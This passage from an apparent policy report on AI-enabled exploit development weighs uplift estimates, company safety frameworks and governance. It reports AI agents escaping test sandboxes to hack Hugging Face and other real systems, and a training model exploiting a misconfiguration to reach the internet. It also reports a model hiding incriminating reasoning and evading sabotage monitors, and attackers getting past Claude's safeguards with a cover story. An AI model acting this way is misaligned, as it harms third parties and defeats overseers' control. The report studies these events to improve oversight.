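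Estimated risk fell for ransomware against large companies and for the theft of weapons designs. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is plausible for a group that already has good tools and a settled routine. But the estimates also fell partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers an average that depends on a few very high values.

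The estimated risk can fall even when a simulated expert expects more attacks, because a narrower range can lower the mean. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the method calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. In an invented example, the baseline has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100, so the mean is 23.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI will make attacks somewhat more common raises the most likely value to 12 but gives a range of only 5 to 25, and the mean drops to 13. The two falls in estimated risk are therefore weak evidence that AI made those attackers less dangerous.

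### How uncertain the estimates are

The baselines are very uncertain even before accounting for AI. For ransomware against small companies, Murray and colleagues estimate that there are 10 suitable gangs (range 1 to 40), each making 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500). Multiplying the low values gives 75 attempts a year, and multiplying the high values gives 20,000. The figure of 10 gangs comes from assuming 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware operators, then estimating what share have the right size, targets and methods. The evidence for those shares often conflicts. For example, published figures for how many ransomware attacks involve data theft range from 30% to 96%, depending on the source and what it counts.

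Using AI to simulate experts adds further uncertainty to the estimates. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs or the size of the loss were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. If the human experts were right, the risk estimates for the other eight scenarios, which only the simulated experts assessed, are probably too low. But no outcome data shows which group was closer, and the human experts also disagreed among themselves. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder.

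Some of that disagreement was about how attackers run their business. In the workshop, several experts doubted that AI would bring in many new gangs, because joining an established ransomware operation takes trust and money as well as skill. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can download.

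The AI that the paper calls "current" is also out of date. Murray and colleagues ran their final simulations in October 2025, when the best Cybench score they used was 55%. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, high enough for other researchers to reject the benchmark as saturated. The estimates also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model and that defenders don't respond. The method can't calculate a percentage increase for a kind of attack that nobody carries out yet, because the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their model is more useful for finding out which assumption is behind a disagreement, such as whether staff or exploits limit the number of attacks.

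### Estimating the effect of a release

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this arithmetic to developers' decisions about how widely to release a model. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, including spending on security but not stolen intellectual property. By comparison, victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. A model that raised cybercrime by 10% would add $50 billion a year in costs by the global estimate, but less than $2 billion by the FBI's figure.

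They then multiply the added harm by an exposure factor that depends on how people get the model. The factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's public service, and lower when only vetted users have access. It can be higher when anyone can download the model, since users can then remove its safeguards. Under their central assumptions, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that a public release would add about $67 billion a year in harm.

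Anterola and colleagues describe all these inputs as their own illustrative assumptions. The $1 billion figure they use for comparison comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident, not to a year's total. Their estimate is not independent of the nine scenarios, because they took their step-by-step ransomware probabilities from that research. Their conclusion that a public release would add more than $1 billion depends less on these assumptions than the $67 billion estimate does, since it holds even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. It is much harder to say whether vetting users could cut exposure to 1.5%. That depends on how often impostors pass the checks, how often criminals take over approved accounts and whether anyone steals the model, and developers would have to let auditors measure these things.

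*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) concludes that models cannot yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves. Its evidence of capability comes mainly from The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, which has no defenders. How reassuring the conclusion is depends on what counts as well defended, since OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a real company, in July.

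### Experiments with people

An uplift study directly measures what researchers have to guess when they use the scenario models. Researchers give similar people similar tasks, let only some of the people use the AI model, and compare the results. No controlled uplift study of exploit development appears to have been published. The closest substitutes measure hacking more generally.

In 2024, Meta tested how much its model Llama 3 405B helped 62 employee volunteers carry out simulated cyberattacks. Half were experts in attacking systems, and the others had technical jobs outside security. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that each volunteer spent an hour on one attack without an AI model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama's help. Both attacks had four phases: exploring the network, identifying a vulnerability, exploiting it and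 gaining higher privileges. Volunteers could use search engines in either hour, which made the baseline realistic.

With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about 9 minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than 2 minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed a whole attack with or without the model. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice could have made it look more helpful than it was. Some volunteers had less time in that hour because of meetings, which would have made it look less helpful.

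The study was too small to rule out a useful gain. Suppose 20% of novices can finish some task unaided. A trial with 31 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the model raised that share to about 52%. A rise from 20% to 30% would probably go undetected, even though 50% more novices would succeed. The result is also mainly of historical interest now. In a separate test of whether Llama could attack a machine by itself, every exploitation attempt failed, whereas Mythos Preview has since written 157 exploits in ExploitGym.

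*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice using an AI hacking agent for almost a year and compared the results with those of 29 people who had entered the same competition the year before. A study like this can show how a beginner learns to use the tool, but it can't give an average effect, because the one participant may be unusually talented and a year spent on hacking would improve most people's results even without the agent.

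A trial of exploit development could avoid most of these problems. Researchers would give participants a known vulnerability and a proof of concept, randomly choose who may use the model, and record how many produce a reliable exploit and how long they take. Such a trial would be expensive, because skilled participants are scarce and the work can take days. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can recruit a leading state's spies for an experiment, and that a trial can test only models that already exist.

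### Misuse that companies have observed

Records of real attacks avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment, but they rarely show what the attackers would have done without the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke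 into a small number of them.

The case shows that a capable group found a commercial model worth using in a real campaign and got past its safeguards with a cover story. The story worked because security firms do ask for the same work. The case also suggests that AI could raise the number of operations a given staff can run. If people would otherwise have done everything, and Claude saved 80 to 90% of their time, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The group in the example, with staff for 30 intrusions, could then run 150 to 300, and a large supply of exploits would matter a great deal.

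But the share of the work Claude did does not measure uplift, because the remaining 10 to 20% may include the hardest decisions, and Claude may have done work that people would have skipped. A state-sponsored group might also have attacked the same 30 organisations with its own staff. The percentage also does not show whether Claude developed new exploits or ran existing tools. The figure comes from Anthropic, which holds the usage records and has a commercial interest in how people see its model's abilities and the company's vigilance.

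Malpedia, an online library of malware research, lists 37 GTG labels under Anthropic's wider September 2026 report, *Countering misuse of AI*. The list indicates that the company is tracking many cases, but we can't tell from it how many involved exploits or how much the model added. The 2026 reports from Mandiant and Verizon count breaches instead of misused accounts, so they can include attackers who use any company's model or none. Neither report treats AI as the main cause of the 2025 breaches, but investigators may be unable to tell afterwards whether a person or a model wrote the exploit.

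An AI company can see what its customers ask for but often not what happens to the victims. Incident responders see the damage but seldom the attacker's tools at work. Estimating uplift from real attacks would therefore require both kinds of record for the same attackers, ideally from before and after they began using a model. The break-in at Hugging Face is a partial exception because OpenAI had the agents' own records, but no person had chosen the target, so the case provides little evidence of how much a model helps a human attacker.

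### Whether defenders gain more

Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their scenarios because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner. But vendors can use the same model to find and fix flaws, so estimates that leave this out can't show whether a release does more harm than good.

AI may favor defenders because a software vendor has the source code, can test software before selling it and doesn't need to hide. AI agents already find many flaws. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, which has found 203 confirmed zero-day vulnerabilities in open-source software. If models find flaws faster than programmers create new ones, and maintainers keep up with the fixes, software should gradually become harder to attack.

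Attackers may have the advantage because they need only one unpatched machine, while defenders have to patch them all. Gekker and colleagues warn that even when a fix exists, distribution, integration, cost and an organisation's limited capacity can delay or prevent its adoption. Murray and colleagues cite British government figures suggesting that criminals can usually get an exploit within a week of a patch's release, while 10% of devices may still lack the patch after four months. Discovering more vulnerabilities also gives defenders more patches to install.

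Which side gains more from faster exploit development depends largely on how fast owners patch. The gang in the earlier example needs 21 days to build an exploit for a newly patched flaw, or 2 days with a model. The table shows how long an average system would be open to a working exploit, assuming owners patch half the remaining vulnerable systems every 43 days, the median in Verizon's figures.

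| Days to build the exploit | Days until half the systems have the patch | Average days of exposure per system |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 43 | 44 |
| 2 | 43 | 60 |
| 2 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 |

If the gang speeds up and owners don't, exposure rises by about a third. Owners could cancel the gang's gain by cutting the median patching time to 32 days, Verizon's figure a year earlier. If AI helped them cut it to 10 days, they would be much safer than before, even against the faster gang. The calculation leaves out differences between owners. Gangs look for the owners who patch last, so a shorter median would do little for a hospital that never updates its remote-access device.

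AI may help vendors write patches sooner, and researchers have begun to test this on people. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a trial in which freelance software developers repair vulnerabilities under time pressure, with a target of 60 usable participants. The trial has a crossover design, in which each person works both with and without a model and the order varies, so it avoids the main weakness of Meta's study. But writing patches faster would not shorten the patch gap, because many owners have to test a patch before installing it to make sure nothing else breaks.

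The harm from a zero-day depends largely on who finds the flaw first, so there is a case for giving defenders early access to a powerful model. The value of that head start also depends on how quickly systems are patched. Suppose defenders get a model 60 days before attackers have an equally good one, and a vendor fixes a flaw on the first day. If the median time to patch a system were 43 days, 38% of systems would still be vulnerable when the attackers caught up, compared with fewer than 2% if it were 10 days. Systems whose makers no longer issue patches gain nothing from the head start, and their owners would have to replace them or take them off the internet.

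## How AI companies' frameworks treat cyber capability

Estimates of marginal risk are too uncertain to settle a release decision by themselves. AI companies have instead defined levels of ability in advance and attached precautions to each. In 2026, one of OpenAI's models reached the level at which the company's rules call for a halt to development.

### What OpenAI tracks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The examples in the last column are illustrations and do not come from OpenAI.

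| Criterion | Meaning | Example from exploit development |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a path from the model to severe harm | A model writes exploits for software that hospitals and power companies depend on |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the ability | ExploitGym and similar tests do this in part |
| Severe | Thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars | One hospital group is too small, but a national outage might qualify |
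| Net new | Existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that actor | A small gang attacks thousands of networks with exploits of its own |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can stop it once the outcome has occurred | Machines fail before their owners can install a patch |

The threshold for severe harm is far above the damage done by ordinary cybercrime. Under Anterola and colleagues' central assumptions, a public release could add about $67 billion a year in harm, which is still short of the hundreds of billions that would count as severe. OpenAI says that it guards against smaller harms too. But the framework's test for whether safeguards are good enough covers only severe harm, so a safeguard could pass while failing to stop a small but steady number of ransomware attacks on hospitals.

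Measuring increases in harm from a 2021 baseline makes the framework stricter, because small increases from successive models add up. But if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim that it is.

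### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI counts a model as High in cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Its two examples are automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" and automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model might also qualify by removing some other bottleneck, perhaps by making unreliable exploits reliable.

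OpenAI defines neither "reasonably hardened" nor "operationally relevant", and it doesn't say whose bottleneck the model has to remove. The biological threshold in the same document is more exact, since it concerns novices with a basic technical background and compares them with people who have the tools of 2021. For cyber, it matters whose bottleneck is removed, because a model that reliably writes exploits gives a ransomware gang a capability it lacked but might only reduce a state service's labor costs.

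*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on an AI safety forum, objects to the word "automating". A model could make human hackers much more dangerous without automating anything, and its developer could still argue that it was below the High threshold. The objection is somewhat weaker now because models have since moved quickly from helping hackers to doing much of the work alone. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High since February 2026.

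A model can reach Critical in two ways. For the first, a model equipped with tools must find zero-day vulnerabilities and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. Exploits for n-days, success against a single hardened product, and results that needed a specialist to finish them would not count. For the second, which does not require a zero-day, the model must devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

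OpenAI expects more attacks of existing kinds at the High level and an unprecedented kind of threat at Critical, such as a single person or group with exploits for nearly all software who could attack military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself.

Deciding how many systems count as "many" requires judgement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) based the Critical designation on Astra's benchmark results and on expert tests in which the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Two kinds of product are not obviously "many" critical systems, although a flaw in a popular operating system can affect numerous organisations. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation. Its framework allows this because it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold on all the evidence, not on a score alone.

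### What each level requires

For a model rated High, OpenAI requires security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Misalignment here means the model acts against the intentions of its developer or user.

On misuse, OpenAI has to show that it has dealt with every plausible known route to severe harm in at least one of three ways. It can make the model refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to trick it, monitor use closely enough to catch attackers in time, or restrict access to people it trusts. In the case of the ransomware gang, the model might refuse to write the exploit, a reviewer might close the account before the gang has done much damage, or the gang might never get an account.

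On misalignment, OpenAI may argue that the model cannot act alone, that its values keep it from causing harm, that it reliably follows instructions, that oversight would catch it, or that it cannot reach anything it could damage. OpenAI suggests ways to test these arguments. For example, testers could check oversight by training an agent to be as hostile as possible and measuring how often the monitors detect it. The security controls are more conventional and include strict limits on staff access, approval of important changes by more than one person, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits.

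OpenAI describes these lists as illustrations, so they do not commit it to any particular measure, and they concern High models. For Critical cyber capability, the framework's only instruction is that OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it expects to update the framework before any of its models reaches that level.

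An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, chooses the group's members and makes the final decision, with or without the group's involvement. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

### Astra and the halt clause

OpenAI's evaluators concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that they could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The company released the model four weeks later. In its statements over those weeks, it described a partial pause.

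| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided or announced | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Astra work that did meet them |
| 18 August | It had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run | It still held back some small experimental runs |
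| 1 September | It designated Astra Critical and described the safeguards such a model needs | Preparations for release |
| 3 September | It began to release Astra | Development under the new controls |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announced on 7 August, describes new controls that included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, although the framework uses the word "halt".

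OpenAI had begun the two-week pause because of the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, for the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring.

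The same statement contains the most exact requirements from this period. Programs that run model-written code need stronger isolation, and a single break-in must not be enough to reach the internet. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

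On 1 September OpenAI said that a Critical model's safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using it to develop zero-day exploits for hardened critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards must also quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself. In the same statement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards met the standard for release.

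Whether OpenAI complied with its halt clause depends on when the clause took effect. If it took effect with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI had a standard by then and did not need to halt. If it took effect on 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out Critical, the later requirements did not yet exist and all development of Astra should have stopped. OpenAI's practice supports the earlier date, since it has treated other models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI could best reply that the controls of 7 August were already the beginnings of a standard, and that it paused whatever did not meet them. That is a reasonable way to manage the risk, but a loose reading of "halt".

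OpenAI also specified very little that an outsider could check. It did not say how often a safeguard may fail before it no longer "robustly" prevents misuse, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether its published test results were a pass. In those tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten such requests and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 59%. The real figure could be much lower, because other filters and account reviews come after the model's own refusals, or higher, because attackers learn from their failures.

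Astra also weakened monitoring, one of the safeguards the decision relied on. Much of this monitoring checks the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra could control this reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes got past the company's monitors. OpenAI released the model anyway, on the grounds that it broke safety restrictions less often and that monitoring was a second line of defence.

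### The Frontier Governance Framework and the promised rewrite

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same topics as its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote it mainly to meet new laws in California and the European Union, and says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

The governance framework sets a lower threshold for harm. It covers incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and its dollar threshold is more than a hundred times lower. A coordinated ransomware attack on many hospitals could reach the framework's threshold.

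Its three cyber tiers are also somewhat more specific. Tier 1 includes help with live attacks that use known methods. Tier 2 is close to High but specifies who benefits, covering models that give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The ransomware gang fits that description well. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word.

The consequences of each tier are less definite. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, development and internal use may continue. The company must record why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable events would undermine that judgement, so the document supplies the triggers for review that a risk framework needs. But "acceptable" leaves OpenAI about as much discretion as "sufficiently minimize" does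 in the Preparedness Framework, and neither phrase sets a standard for Critical models.

In August OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite, while the company's statement said that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. OpenAI appears not to have published a third version by the beginning of December 2026. On 28 September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines and said that the company was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI was still using the old levels on 5 November, when, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical.

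OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of its framework. It now wants documentation similar to a safety case before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, though it calls a full safety case an aspiration. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and aviation and nuclear power regulators have long relied on them. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent must already have an approved safety case. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for research, internal use and public release, which may form the substance of a third version of the framework. Until OpenAI adopts a third version, the halt clause of April 2025 remains the formal rule for the next Critical model.

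### How other companies drew the line

Many other developers had published frameworks by the end of 2025. The table compares OpenAI's framework with the 2025 versions of four others: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Companies revise these documents often, and the table shows all five as they stood before the models of 2026.

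| Company | Actor assumed | Baseline | Hardness of target | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | None named | Existing bottlenecks, with tools of 2021 as an example | "Reasonably hardened", or none stated | Safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model, with little or no human help | A threat with no ready precedent | Hardened | Halt until a standard exists, then safeguards during development |
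| Anthropic | None, as there was no formal cyber threshold | None set | None set | Investigate, test and report |
| Google DeepMind | None named | Harm without the model's uplift | None stated, but attacks must have a high impact | Stronger security for the model, and a case that the risk is acceptable before release |
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person | Public research and existing tools | None stated, but vulnerabilities must be new and valuable | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |
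| Meta | None named, as the model automates the attack | What existing tools and resources allow | Fully patched corporate networks, or popular software built to good security standards | Withhold release at one level, stop development at a higher one |

Meta described its targets most concretely. A tester can build a fully patched network that requires two-factor authentication, then see whether a model gets in. OpenAI's phrase "reasonably hardened" doesn't specify what to build. Amazon described the attacker most clearly, so researchers could run an uplift study by recruiting people of the stated skill. Google DeepMind's wording was closest to the idea of marginal risk, but it left the hardest part, how much added harm is too much, to the company's own estimate.

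Companies wrote most of these thresholds with spectacular attacks in mind, but much of the harm comes from old flaws on poorly maintained machines. A model that quickly turns n-days into reliable exploits, but cannot find new flaws or defeat current mitigations, could endanger hospitals that patch late without meeting several of the thresholds. It would not meet Amazon's, which concerned new vulnerabilities, or Meta's, which concerned well-protected systems, and it would fall far short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. It might count as High if OpenAI judged that slow exploit development was a bottleneck.

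Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation but didn't say what level would trigger stronger safeguards. In April 2026, the company withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. A developer can evidently take a drastic precaution without a formal threshold. But if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, critics could not have cited a cyber threshold in the 2025 policy that the release violated.

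### When the model under test is the attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment while working through ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face's systems, an attack no customer had requested. Axios reported that Anthropic then looked for similar cases and found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of further admissions, including the hacking of an Australian government website. It also reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has ruled on that number.

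On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

These incidents exposed a flaw in the order in which the frameworks apply precautions. To measure what an attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. This is sound practice, but it means that testers tell the most dangerous form of the model to hack something before the company has decided which safeguards its release needs. Account checks and trained refusals, the usual defences against misuse by people, provide no protection during these tests.

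OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment did not fill the gap. At the High level, the framework requires them for "large-scale internal deployment", and it's unclear whether a test counts. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of leading models and on its main reinforcement-learning runs. It monitored some, but not all, of the other runs in which a model used tools. After the break-in, it stopped its leading models from working in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided task by task which work could resume.

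Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework anticipated part of the danger. It warned that a model good at hacking, if it could also act alone for long periods, might get round OpenAI's isolation and monitoring and so undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. But it placed long-range autonomy among the "research categories", abilities that OpenAI studies without a formal threshold. Amazon's threshold matched the events of 2026 even less, since it assumed a moderately skilled person who wanted to find vulnerabilities.

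Better monitoring would probably have helped in the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed records of the incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test, because OpenAI built the system after studying that incident. The September case is better evidence. The monitors flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The model had already reached the internet, so the monitoring limited the incident but didn't prevent it.

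OpenAI has since added a central switch, the Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Each research task needs its permission before the model can produce an answer, and the models stop if the Control Room itself fails. OpenAI no longer relies on the researchers who run a task to build in a way to stop it.

The company also tested whether Astra would repeat the July incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting weaknesses in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, tried to exploit them in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. However, the company had paid special attention to this behaviour when training Astra, and the test resembled a known incident, so Astra might behave differently when faced with other weaknesses.

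### What critics found in the wording

Three critiques from 2025 anticipated parts of the dispute over Astra. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* closely compares version 2 with the previous version. It welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal use, which the earlier text had covered in one sentence. Its main complaint is that OpenAI never states a level of assurance. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but a company could say that about any model, however dangerous, because the framework doesn't define "sufficiently". OpenAI used the same phrase when it cleared Astra for release.

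The post also argues that behavioural tests may not be able to prove a model trustworthy, because a model could deliberately cause harm so rarely that testers would be unlikely to see it. This objection applies to OpenAI's results for Astra, although they are still useful evidence about common failures. The post was less prescient about misuse, which it considered relatively low-stakes because a developer can withdraw a model after the first small abuses. This reasoning holds for a customer with an account but less well for an exploit, which keeps working on unpatched machines after its author loses access to the model.

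Coggins, Saeri and colleagues analyzed version 2 more systematically in September 2025. They classified what OpenAI demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows in it, and compared its coverage with a large catalogue of AI risks maintained at MIT. They found that OpenAI asks for evaluation of only a small minority of those risks and lets its chief executive deploy even very dangerous systems. Their conclusion is also the paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

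The finding about the chief executive is hard to dispute, since the framework gives leadership every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The point about coverage is weaker, because a framework restricted to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths will omit most of a catalogue that includes much smaller harms. For exploit development, which the framework does cover, the lack of a guarantee matters more than the missing topics. An analysis of wording also can't show how a company behaves. For example, OpenAI's 11-day stop in September went beyond version 2, which does not require a pause after an incident.

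Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They used 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and govern the whole process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 52%.

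The overall percentages depend on how the graders weighted their criteria, and a company with a thorough document could still ignore it. The gaps that the companies share are more informative. Companies generally stated no numerical limit on the risk they would accept and did not make clear which capabilities would lead them to pause development. OpenAI's halt clause is a partial exception because it ties a stop to a capability. In August 2026, however, OpenAI could satisfy the clause by writing the missing standard itself after it had already built the model.

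### The companies' case for discretion

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document" that the company will change as it learns. A good argument for this is that a list of safeguards fixed in April 2025 would not have reflected the lesson of July 2026, that isolation fails if one break-in gives access to the internet. A fixed list might also have obliged staff to maintain measures that no longer worked. OpenAI adds that AI models develop unexpected abilities at each new level, which makes it harder to write a safety case for them than for an aircraft.

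Fixed numerical thresholds have their own problems. ExploitBench went from demanding to saturated within four months, so a threshold tied to its scores would soon have stopped being meaningful. Old vulnerabilities in a model's training data can also inflate its score and trigger an unwarranted halt. Using judgement let OpenAI give more weight to expert tests on hardened systems.

Delay and strict safeguards also hinder defenders, who could use the model to find flaws before attackers do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's filters may flag legitimate activity as misuse and stop long-running tasks, including some unrelated to security. A company that could never relax a rule might keep such filters long after they had begun to do more harm than good.

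The commercial argument for shared standards is that a company with strict safeguards falls behind less strict competitors. OpenAI says that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing its most capable models, without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman therefore propose that every company be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of ability. They leave open who would enforce this requirement.

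They suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, as the main metric alongside other evaluations. Perplexity alone would be a poor guide to exploit development, because further training or better tools can make a model much better at hacking while barely changing its perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

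These arguments best support a company's freedom to add precautions or to treat a doubtful model as Critical, which does the public little harm. Letting the company decide after the tests what counts as adequate is harder to defend, because by then it has spent heavily on the model and wants to release it. OpenAI could limit that discretion, and keep the freedom to be more cautious, by publishing its Critical standard before it tests its next model, with figures for how often each safeguard may fail. It could still revise the figures later if it gave its reasons.

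Outside assessors could make it easier to judge how OpenAI uses its discretion. Version 2 provides for independent testing only when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible. In November 2026, partly to meet a commitment to the White House, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. The assessors will see model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems that no outsider could examine before. They can report how often a safeguard fails, but OpenAI has not yet said what failure rate would stop it from releasing a Critical model.

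## How governments define and test cyber-capable models

A company that sets its own threshold for dangerous capability also decides whether its model has crossed it. Governments can define that capability themselves, and they tried this with exploit tools long before AI models could write working exploits. The attempt went badly at first, for reasons that also apply to models.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

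The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states to coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. Each member writes the agreed list of controlled items into its own law. In December 2013 the members added tools for breaking into computers, partly because companies had been selling surveillance software to repressive governments.

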